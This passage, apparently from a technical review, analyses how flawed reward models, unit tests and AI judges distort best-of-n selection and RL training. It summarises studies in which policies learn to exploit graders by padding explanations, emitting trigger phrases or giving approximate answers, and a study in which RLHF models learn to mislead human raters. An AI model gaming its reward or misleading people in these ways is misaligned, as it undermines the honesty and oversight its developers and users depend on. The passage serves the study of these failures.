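p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as n grows. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.36, the ceiling is about 74 percent. False rejections without false acceptances impose no ceiling, since they only increase the number of draws needed.

The ceiling is harder to raise when the rating comes from unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because a faulty program that passes them once will normally pass again. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, as the rating and much larger test suites as gold labels. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suites. As a result, some weaker models could not match a single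 attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Resampling also changes the mix of tasks that passing programs come from. Tasks that need many attempts before a program passes tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. Programs that pass after many attempts are therefore less likely to be correct than those that pass early, even when the tests stay the same. When Stroebl and colleagues included a penalty for returning a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation.

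### Persistent errors in automatic graders

Experiments that add noise to ratings often draw new random errors each time the data is used. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) contrasts these errors, in training on programming tasks, with those of an actual test suite, which makes the same mistakes on the same tasks every time. In earlier work, flipping verdicts at random, with new flips on each pass through the data, did little damage at rates up to 15 percent.

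*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders and concludes that random errors mostly slow training, although they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Errors are more dangerous when a grader accepts wrong answers because of some feature the policy can learn to produce. These errors can stall or ruin training even if they are uncommon at first. Different graders also seem to commonly make the same errors. In one study the review cites, nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, so a panel of judges may correct far fewer errors than its size suggests.

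The survey also includes a grader whose error rate depended on which model wrote the answers. As that model became stronger, the share of wrong answers the grader accepted (its false acceptance rate) rose from 32 to 83 percent. Nobody had trained the stronger models against this grader, so the result shows that the mix of wrong answers affects the error rate, but not that optimization was responsible for the increase.

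In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of optimization. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a grader that had the exact answers, and chose which errors to add to its grading. When the errors were random, the false acceptance rate stayed constant by construction, and training was slower but ended at a similar accuracy. Another version of the grader also accepted wrong answers close enough to the right number. The models learned to give approximate answers, and the false acceptance rate reached nearly 100 percent by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, so the rewards gave the models little more to learn from, and accuracy leveled off below what the exact grader achieved.

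The experimenters then halved the tolerated range, so the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right number. This grader was strictly more accurate on any fixed set of outputs, and it started with a lower false acceptance rate. Yet the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially the larger of the two, probably because the one-sided reward pushed the model toward systematic over- or underestimates. Anyone who chose between the two graders by their error rates on ordinary outputs would have picked the one that produced less accurate models.

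### Rare outputs and the top of the ranking

In the accept/reject example, 5 percent of the base policy's outputs were wrong but convincing, so even a small audit would have included a few. A much rarer fault can still determine which output best-of-n returns.

Rank the possible outputs for a prompt by rating, and let u be the share of them that an output outranks. Let Q(u) be the average quality of outputs at rank u. An output at rank u wins if the other n − 1 draws all fall below it, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws can be the winner. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

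∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Gui and colleagues, who credit the identity to earlier work, use it to show which outputs matter at each n. The weight on ranks above u is 1 − uⁿ. The top 1 percent of outputs has 1 percent of the weight when n = 1, about half when n = 64, and 92 percent when n = 256. The weights depend only on the order of the ratings, so rescaling the ratings doesn't change them.

Under a hypothetical grader that ranks answers from 0 to 1, an answer at rank u is correct with probability u, except that the top 0.1 percent of answers are all wrong. This exception lowers the base policy's accuracy only from 50 to about 49.9 percent.

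for every 0.05 percent of answers it affects, or 0.1 points in all, from 50 to 49.9 percent. A random sample of 1,000 answers misses it entirely 37 percent of the time. Best-of-n at first does very well with this grader, and accuracy peaks at 94 percent with 31 draws. It then falls to 77 percent with 256 draws and 36 percent with 1,024.

Gui and colleagues show that one more draw changes the expected quality of best-of-n by the integral of uⁿ(1 − u) against the increments of Q, the expected quality at rating rank u. Here uⁿ(1 − u) is the chance that the highest-rated of the first n draws lies below rank u and the new draw lies above it. Extra draws can therefore lower expected quality only if Q falls somewhere as the rating rises. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the expected quality of best-of-n also has at most one peak as n grows.

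They also bound the damage from a fault that lies entirely in the top fraction δ of the ranking. Compared with a grader that lacks the fault, the expected quality of best-of-n changes by at most

(highest quality − lowest quality) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ).

The last factor is the chance that at least one of the n draws lands in the top fraction δ. This chance is roughly nδ when nδ is small, so a fault has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. For the same reason, a test on far fewer than 1/δ ordinary outputs will probably include none from that fraction and so miss the fault.

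Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 random outputs and finds no faulty ones, where a faulty output is a bad one that gets a top rating. If the true fault rate were 0.3 percent, the auditor would still get this result about 5 percent of the time, so the auditor cannot rule out that rate at the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, best-of-256 would draw at least one faulty output 54 percent of the time, and it would return that output whenever nothing else scored higher. To show with the same confidence that best-of-256 draws a faulty output at most 5 percent of the time, the auditor would have to check about 15,000 outputs and find no faulty ones.

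The 54 percent is an upper limit because faults may cluster. If 0.3 percent of prompts always produced faulty outputs and the rest never did, best-of-256 would fail on only 0.3 percent of prompts. The audit also does not show that any faults exist, and Gui and colleagues found them rare in their experiments with actual reward models.

### Low average error does not guarantee a good result

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data, but a low average error doesn't guarantee that the highest-rated outputs are good. In an invented example, 99 percent of a base policy's outputs have quality 0.5 and a rating of exactly 0.5, while the other 1 percent have quality 0.1 and a rating of 0.6. The root-mean-square error is only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But best-of-100 draws at least one of the bad outputs 63 percent of the time and then always returns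 one, so expected quality drops from about 0.50 to 0.25.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for any sufficiently large n, there is a combination of base policy, ratings and true quality for which best-of-n falls short of a good alternative policy by at least about √n · ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the root-mean-square rating error on the base policy's outputs. The proof relies on outputs that are improbable under the base policy but likely to appear among n draws. As in the example above, a fault with probability 1/n can have an error of √n · ε without raising the root-mean-square error above ε.

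They also prove an upper bound on the shortfall, with one term that shrinks like 1/n and another that grows like √n · ε. More draws make it more likely that the candidates include a good output, but also that they include a badly overrated one. The best n balances these two effects, and it depends on quantities that developers usually don't know and that may differ between prompts.

Other ways of using the same ratings cannot remove the problem completely. Huang and colleagues show that any selection method will in some cases fall short of a better policy by at least a quarter of √C · ε, where C measures how far that policy is from the base policy. They propose a method that penalizes chi-squared divergence. It comes within a constant factor of this limit, and its guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

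Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the average error on an optimized policy's outputs is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² equals n²/(2n − 1), so the factor is roughly √(n/2). With a root-mean-square error of 0.05 and n = 256, the average error on the selected outputs could be as high as 0.57, more than half of the scale. This is the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. The bound also requires the divergence to be finite, so it doesn't apply to a policy that produces outputs the training data could never have contained.

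### Why reinforcement learning can go further

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy, because the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. By contrast, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), which, as Huang and colleagues point out, can be exponentially large.

Suppose the base policy produces a certain bad output once in a billion attempts, so rarely that no realistic audit of the policy would include it. Suppose also that this output is rated 1 and every other output is rated 0.5. Best-of-256 returns the bad output about once in four million attempts. The optimal KL-penalized policy with β = 0.02 produces it about 99 percent of the time, because the optimization multiplies its odds by exp(0.5/0.02), which is about 72 billion.

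Training may never find this optimum, because it rewards only outputs the model samples. But reinforcement learning samples from the current policy, which changes during training, so it can approach an improbable output in stages. Suppose ten stylistic habits each appear independently in a tenth of the base policy's outputs, so that all ten appear together once in ten billion outputs. If each habit alone raises the rating slightly, training can make each appear in 90 percent of outputs, and 35 percent of outputs then have all ten. Raters' reactions to each habit alone may poorly predict their reactions to all ten together.

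Whether training amplifies a fault also depends on whether the fault tends to appear in correct or wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues tested this with graders that accepted any answer containing a chosen three-word phrase. Accuracy collapsed when the phrase was frequent at the start and appeared mostly in wrong answers. Rarer phrases that appeared mostly in wrong answers became rarer still and did no harm, because the correct answers that training rewarded seldom contained them. Rare phrases that accompanied correct answers spread along with them, and accuracy leveled off once the phrase alone was enough to earn the reward. But all the phrases came from a pool that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the untrained model's outputs, so even the rare ones were common enough to turn up in an ordinary audit. The experiment doesn't show how often training finds faults that are thousands of times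 rarer.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that an overrated bad output can slow reinforcement learning even without the highest rating, as long as its rating is above the policy's current average. The policy moves toward that output and may stall there before it finds anything better. Best-of-n would discard the same output whenever another draw had a higher rating.

Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for automatic graders come from fixed sets of outputs. They think these rates may understate how often a policy in training produces wrong answers that the grader accepts, but they found no study that had measured the difference directly during reinforcement learning.

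### A definition tied to the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues call a rating U an r-correlated proxy for quality V if the two have a positive correlation r over the base policy's outputs. The definition depends only on those outputs, so U and V can diverge by any amount on outputs that the base policy never produces.

Earlier definitions were stricter. One required the rating to be equivalent to quality up to scaling, and another required the two to differ by no more than a fixed amount everywhere. Realistic ratings seldom meet either condition. Requiring a positive correlation is less strict, but it still excludes ratings that were never sensible, such as −V. Maximizing −V would lower quality, but not because optimization had broken a proxy that worked before.

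Their main theorem limits how much harm optimization can do. Measure the gain in quality and the gain in rating from the base policy to a new policy π, each in units of its standard deviation on the base policy. Then

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) · [gain in rating − √((1 − r²) · χ²(π‖π₀))].

In standard units, the rating is r times the quality plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality and has variance 1 − r². The remainder averages zero on the base policy and at most √((1 − r²)χ²) on a policy at divergence χ² from it. Any gain in rating beyond that must come from quality.

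Suppose the ratings are Gaussian on the base policy and their correlation with quality is 0.9. Best-of-16 raises the average rating by about 1.77 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.66 standard deviations. Best-of-64 raises the rating by about 2.34 standard deviations, but the subtracted term is now 2.44, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. Quality may still improve, as it would if the error were independent and Gaussian, but a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary outputs is not enough to establish that.

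The theorem suggests penalizing chi-squared divergence during training. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in RLHF, using a large reward model's score as the measure of quality and a smaller reward model as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. At the best penalty strengths, the score was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the usual KL penalty. Staying close to the base policy clearly mattered in this experiment, but the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between KL training runs.

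When a system acts over many steps, choices that look ordinary individually can lead to situations that the base policy rarely encounters. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the situations that policies reach as well as the choices they make. For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

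## Experiments with automatic graders and known correct answers

When a program can check the answers to a task, experimenters can measure a flawed grader's error on every output before and after optimization. They can also add errors deliberately and choose what those errors depend on, which they cannot do with human raters. These experiments show how optimization affects a given pattern of errors, but they do not show which pattern human raters have, because an automatic grader's mistakes may differ from a person's.

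### Gold reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the usual design for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the true quality. This model labeled pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

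Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Two formulas fit the gain in gold score well:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the smaller reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at d = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

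If the error were Gaussian and independent of quality, the optimal KL-penalized policy would instead raise quality in a straight line with no peak, by √2·Var(V)/SD(U) times d, where SD is the standard deviation. Best-of-n would follow nearly the same line. The term −βd² in the best-of-n formula measures how far the results depart from this line. A heavy-tailed independent error could also bend the curve, but Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is the more likely cause. They also cite arguments that strong optimization forces a trade-off between the two. For example, if an answer has limited space, every sentence that pleases the grader without informing the reader takes the place of one that would inform.

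This experiment had no noise from human raters. Each smaller model gave the same output the same score every time, so all its errors were persistent. The gold score is itself only another model's rating, and optimization can cause errors in that rating too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against judges that reason before they answer also got undeservedly high scores from the gold judge. Checks against known correct answers avoid this problem.

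### Reward models on real pools of answers

Gui and colleagues looked for the same decline in best-of-n with 13 reward models and five sets of tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They took 32 answers to each prompt from a public collection that records which answers are correct. They then computed a "tail excess" for each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, which is the accuracy of the four top-rated answers minus the accuracy of all 32. A negative value means that the top-rated answers are correct less often than answers picked at random.

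Six of the 65 values were negative, all from the programming tasks. The problem was therefore rare overall but affected nearly half of the reward models on code. With one of them, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when the model chose between two programs and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start. Choosing among 32 programs instead of taking one at random lowered accuracy by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B.

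Most of these failures were visible on ordinary outputs. If a reward model makes selection harmful even with two candidates, it ranks ordinary programs badly, and a simple test of pairwise ranking can show this. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test whether the limit helped. Both tail excess (AUC 0.983) and ordinary ranking accuracy (AUC 0.972) predicted where it would help, and the difference between them was well within the margin of error. (AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random case where the limit helped above a random case where it didn't, so 0.5 is guessing.) Only Eurus clearly showed mild selection helping and stronger selection hurting. However, a pool of 32 answers cannot reveal faults that appear once in thousands of outputs.

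The spread of the top scores, which can be calculated without known correct answers, had an AUC of only 0.355. Starling-7B also belongs to the family in which Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores. The shape of the score distribution therefore gave no warning, because it doesn't show whether the high scores belong to good programs or bad ones.

The limit on n raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points on average over all 65. A softer selection rule, applied to every combination, did about as well. The audit's main advantage is that it identifies which reward model and task are at risk, but it requires correct answers for a sample of outputs.

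In a second experiment, the results depended on how the reward model received its input. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B received both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no clear decline up to 256 candidates. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. But hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format caused no clear decline, so the missing question alone doesn't explain the drop. The changed format may have contributed.

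### Training on weak tests

Best-of-n can only pick from what the base policy produces, whereas a model might learn new ways to satisfy a flawed grader during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tests this with naturally occurring errors in a widely used test suite. The original MBPP programming tasks have about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more per task. The author trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones, with all else the same. The author fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

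After 400 training steps, with five runs of each version, the model trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out tasks than the model trained on the original tests. The 95 percent upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5-point margin set in advance. Both versions improved on the base model by roughly 2 to 3 points on held-out MBPP tasks. However, the version trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. The weaker original tests therefore greatly overstated performance without measurably harming what the model learned.

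An audit before training predicted which tasks would be prone to undeserved rewards. The base model wrote only 16 programs for each task, and the audit measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewards that were undeserved during training. On tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the undeserved rewards.

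However, sixteen samples were too few to show that a task's tests were sound. Training later exposed weak tests on 74 tasks that had looked clean. The audit also shows where errors will concentrate but not how much damage they will do. On held-out tasks with weak tests, the model trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse in the Qwen experiment but 1.4 points better when the experiment was repeated with a DeepSeek coding model.

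The gold labels also contained errors. An inspection of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests confirmed only 48 percent as wrong. The others included correct programs that a faulty extra test rejected and programs that timed out. Gui and colleagues also measured correctness on MBPP+, so some of the top-rated programs they counted as wrong may have been right.

### Selected errors and learned errors

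The wrong programs in this experiment seem to have come from the base model. Of the base model's programs that passed the original tests, 15.3 percent failed the extra ones. During training, that share was 14.5 percent in the first quarter and 15.2 percent in the last. Three untrained models, including the Qwen model, already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs in 9 of the 11 most persistent cases. Where the tests let through the most wrong programs, all 55 programs confirmed to be wrong were different, so the model was not repeating a single trick.

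The form of the reward helps to explain this. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. A wrong program that passes the tests gets exactly the same reward as a correct one, so training has no direct reason to prefer either. In the simple model where optimization reweights outputs by their rating alone, all passing programs for a task gain probability in the same proportion. Take an invented task:

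| | Correct | Wrong but passes | Fails | Wrong among passing programs | Passing among wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| Optimized policy | 72% | 18% | 10% | 20% | 64% |

The false acceptance rate, in the last column, almost quadruples because programs that fail the tests become rarer. But accuracy also rises, and a program that passes is as likely to be correct as before. This pattern comes from selecting errors the model already made. If the model had learned to exploit the tests, the share of wrong programs among those that pass would also have risen. When a study reports only the false acceptance rate, readers cannot tell which of the two happened.

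The models had some opportunity to learn to pass the tests with faulty programs, because in 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that earned the reward failed the extra tests. Extending training to 800 steps still showed no growth in the share of such groups. That result is fairly firm for the DeepSeek model, but for a small Llama model, the experiment would probably have missed a total rise of about four points.

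### Answers found after many attempts

Mathematics answers, like programs, are more often wrong when a grader accepts them only after many attempts. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic grader accepted an answer. Human experts judged a random sample of the accepted answers and found 28 percent wrong after two attempts, 35 percent after three or four, and 49 percent after five to eight. Two language models that judged the same answers found less than half as many errors in most of the groups, so an experiment that relies on such judges for its gold labels may badly underestimate how many accepted answers are wrong.

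These percentages are the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which depends on how often the model is right as well as on the grader's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a grader accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and all correct ones, 9 percent of accepted answers are wrong when the model is right half of the time, and 47 percent when it is right a tenth of the time. Rao and colleagues approximate the share of answers that pass as one divided by the number of attempts. With that approximation and the midpoints of the two wider groups, their figures imply a false acceptance rate that falls from about 22 percent to 12 and then 8 percent. The estimate is crude, but it shows that the rising percentages don't mean the grader became easier to fool.

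In the same paper, Rao and colleagues also deliberately changed the recorded answer to "0" for a fifth of the training problems and trained a Llama model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. With 16 attempts at each problem, the model found an answer that matched a false "0" for 28.1 percent of the samples, compared with 4.3 percent with two attempts. They present this as a danger of heavy sampling. Yet after four rounds of training, the model with 16 attempts scored 19.1 percent on mathematics tests, while the one with two attempts scored 12.7 percent. The extra attempts also produced about four times as many training pairs, which apparently outweighed the additional errors.

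### Redrawn errors and errors fixed to an output

If errors are redrawn at each rating, training should average them out. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP programming problems and flipped verdicts at random, with new flips each time a problem came up. Without flips, the model's average score late in training was 0.890, where 1 means that every program passes every test. The score stayed within 0.01 of that at flip rates up to 20 percent and within about 0.02 at 30 percent, then dropped substantially at 40 percent. The margins of error allow for somewhat larger losses, such as up to 0.029 at 20 percent.

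Part of this tolerance comes from how the experimenters added the errors. In the main experiment, each flip reversed all the verdicts for a group of answers to the same problem. GRPO uses only differences within the group, so a flip exactly reverses that group's training signal. If flips happen with probability p, the average signal is 1 − 2p times the correct one, which points in the right direction as long as p is below one half. Flipping individual verdicts can instead scramble the order within a group. At a flip rate of 10 percent, the best score was 0.891 with group flips and 0.864 with individual flips, although the comparison is based on few repetitions.

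Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The best score with a 30-billion-parameter judge was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with the actual tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and the score later fell to 0.652 while the judge's ratings kept rising. They ran each judge only once, and the judges differed in how often they erred as well as in which errors they made. Still, rating and quality diverged with the weaker judge, which did not happen with the random flips.

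Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same flawed graders for best-of-n and for training. The model had 1 billion parameters and answered grade-school math problems from GSM8K. For best-of-n, it wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions, and 20.9 percent of the answers were correct.

| Verdicts flipped | Accuracy of best-of-32 | Share of the possible gain kept |
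|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.772 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.531 | 57% |
| 30% | 0.287 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.211 | about 0% |

Even a low rate of grading errors makes selection much less accurate on hard questions, where wrong answers far outnumber correct ones. If a model is right once in 20 attempts, 32 answers contain about 1.6 correct ones and 30.4 wrong ones. A grader with a 10 percent flip rate accepts about 1.4 of the correct answers and 3 of the wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers is right about a third of the time. Selection still never did worse than picking at random from all the answers, as the theorems predict for independent errors.

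Training was less affected by wrong verdicts. With correct verdicts, 80 steps raised accuracy on the test questions from 0.183 to 0.444. With 10 percent of verdicts flipped, two runs reached 0.421 and 0.459, gains 91 and 106 percent as large. With 30 percent flipped, two runs achieved 61 and 83 percent of the gain from correct verdicts, measured after 60 steps on a separate set of questions. Only one run used correct verdicts, so small differences mean little.

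Hou determined each flip by a fixed calculation on the text of the answer, so within a run the same answer to the same question always got the same verdict. These are persistent errors by the definition used so far, and asking the grader again would not have corrected them. But changing a single word could change the verdict, so the model could not learn what kind of answer the grader wrongly accepts. A persistent error therefore misleads training only if it also goes with some feature that the model can reproduce in new answers.

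### Errors that a model can learn to cause

The exponential weighting e^{λU} shows when training spreads such a feature. Suppose a share f of a policy's outputs has it. As λ increases from zero, f changes at a rate of

f × (average rating of outputs with the feature − average rating of all outputs).

In an invented example, a model's answers get an average rating of 0.6, and the few that contain a certain word are right 10 percent of the time. If the grader accepts every answer with that word, those answers get an average rating of 1, and training makes the word more common. If the grader accepts all of the right answers with the word but only half of the wrong ones, their average rating is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is below 0.6. The grader still makes many errors in this second case, but they become less common as training makes the word rarer.

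The experiments by Egashira and colleagues match this account. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy in these experiments tracked the product of the feature's initial frequency and the extra reward it brought. When the grader accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent. When it accepted such answers only half of the time, the feature did not spread. Egashira and colleagues conclude that one cannot predict which of these outcomes will occur from overall error rates.

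Replacing the flawed grader with a correct one at every tenth step was enough to reduce a plateau to a delay. Preventing a collapse required a correct grader at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a less artificial flaw. They asked a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The rules covered 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which facts mattered in each. The true score rewards an explanation for citing all the relevant facts and penalizes it for citing irrelevant ones. The experimenters trained the model with flawed versions of this score for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731 on rule sets that it had not seen. These are results from single runs:

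| Grader used in training | Grader's own score at the end of training | True score on new rule sets |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| Unaware of one rule | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| 5% random errors per fact | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| 15% random errors per fact | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| 30% random errors per fact | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the allow/block decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited facts suffice | 1.000 | 0.667 |

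The last grader did not penalize irrelevant facts, so the model learned to pad its explanations. The average number of facts it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. On new rule sets, the grader gave the explanations from the first of these runs an average score of 0.940.

Random errors lowered the true score about as much as padding did. With error rates of 15 and 30 percent, the model ended up worse than it started, although the paper describes random errors as merely diluting the training signal. (An error rate of 15 percent for each of ten facts affects about 80 percent of explanations.) The main difference is that the grader's scores were poor with random errors, which would alert a developer to a problem, but nearly perfect with padding.

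The grader that was missing one rule caused no measurable harm. It gave scores that were much too low but still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on the order.

Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes from an audit that used no model outputs. They wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two. The grader that ignored irrelevant facts preferred the worse explanation 21 percent of the time. Because they included padding deliberately, the audit did not depend on how often the base policy padded its explanations, but they had to think of padding to include it.

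This grader also caused harm in all ten repetitions with other software and models, and the harm was statistically clear in seven. The loss relative to the exact grader was smaller in the repetitions, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the explanations the experimenters tested accounts for the difference.

### Why weak tests and weak judges gave different results

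The flawed MBPP tests and the 4-billion-parameter judge both made persistent errors, but quality declined only with the judge. A missing test on one task lets through particular wrong programs, which need not resemble the wrong programs that pass on other tasks. A language model judge, however, may respond to a feature that any answer can contain. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept answers with generic openings, and training against it led the policy to produce "Thought Process:" as 94 percent of its outputs. In another study, training against an accept/reject judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics, mostly to empty answers.

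Their survey also reports how errors changed during training in a study of medical questions, where a weak judge checked answers against lists of criteria. Of the criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39 to 65 percent. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Because the figure is a share of what the judge accepted, its increase is evidence that the weak judge's approval became less trustworthy, which a rising false acceptance rate would not be.

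Random errors also gave conflicting results, which depended on the model as well as on the errors. In one study in the survey, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0 percent on competition mathematics after training with the verdicts flipped for 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30 percent were flipped.

### Small models and short runs

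Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen models can also improve for reasons unrelated to the grader. In one study, a Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points on a standard test after training with random rewards and 29.1 points after training with correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped, but one possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. So if a Qwen model improves after training with a flawed grader, that is weak evidence that the grader's errors are harmless.

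Short runs may stop before a problem appears. Hou's comparison lasted 80 steps, Arunkumar and colleagues' runs lasted 150, and the longest run on weak tests lasted 800. Gupta and Joshi cite work on models that grade themselves, in which even the most stable setups collapsed by about 1,000 steps. Self-grading differs from grading with fixed tests, but these collapses show that a few hundred stable steps don't guarantee a stable outcome.

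Small models may also make errors that are unusually easy to see. In an additional exploratory experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* asked stronger models to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original tests, without running them. On programs by the small trained models, GPT-5.6 had an AUC of about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, then judged their own and each other's programs, which nobody had optimized to deceive a judge. Their AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.64 in both cases.

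## Human raters before and after RLHF: the question-answering and coding study

Experiments with automatic graders cannot show which outputs mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024; published at ICLR 2025) asked people to judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF, and compared their verdicts with gold labels. After RLHF, people accepted wrong outputs far more often in both question answering and coding. A later critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the training code cut most passages short and that a corrected version of one experiment made the model more accurate. The critique did not repeat the human study, so all the human-rater figures come from the original paper.

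### Three rewards and one hypothesis

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. Correctness, which is what developers want, corresponds to quality (V). The human verdict, which a person reaches in limited time, corresponds to the rating (U). The training reward is an automatic stand-in for the human verdict, such as a reward model.

They hypothesize that the policy learns to raise the training reward without becoming more correct, and that human approval rises too because people have similar weaknesses. For example, if people are misled by rhetoric, a reward model trained on their judgments may reward it. A policy that becomes more rhetorical to raise its reward will then also mislead people. They call this "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", to distinguish it from experiments in which researchers prompt or train a model to deceive.

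The hypothesis requires the training reward and the human raters to make some of the same mistakes. For a single prompt, let R(y) be the training reward for a wrong output y and e(y) the chance that a person accepts it. If training multiplies each output's probability by exp(λR(y)), the human false acceptance rate changes, as λ grows, at a rate of

Cov(e(y), R(y)),

with the covariance taken over the policy's current wrong outputs. If the training reward favors wrong outputs that people also tend to accept, the covariance is positive and people accept more wrong outputs. If it favors wrong outputs for reasons that have no bearing on human judgment, the policy can exploit the reward without misleading people any more than before.

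### Tasks, models and training rewards

The question-answering task uses QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question has four options, and three to five people with no time limit determined the correct one. Wen and colleagues kept the correct option and the wrong option that received the most votes. The model picks one of the two and writes an argument for it.

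The coding task uses APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. The model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test.

Both models had 7 billion parameters. The base policy for question answering was a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 531 examples of answers with arguments. The base policy for coding was a DeepSeek-Coder model fine-tuned on reference solutions to 2,148 problems. The experimenters then optimized each model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

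For question answering, they ran the training separately with two reward models:

- The task-specific reward model learned from human judgments of arguments for answers to such questions. People or GPT-4 had written the arguments, and the judges had no time limit.
- The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' replies.

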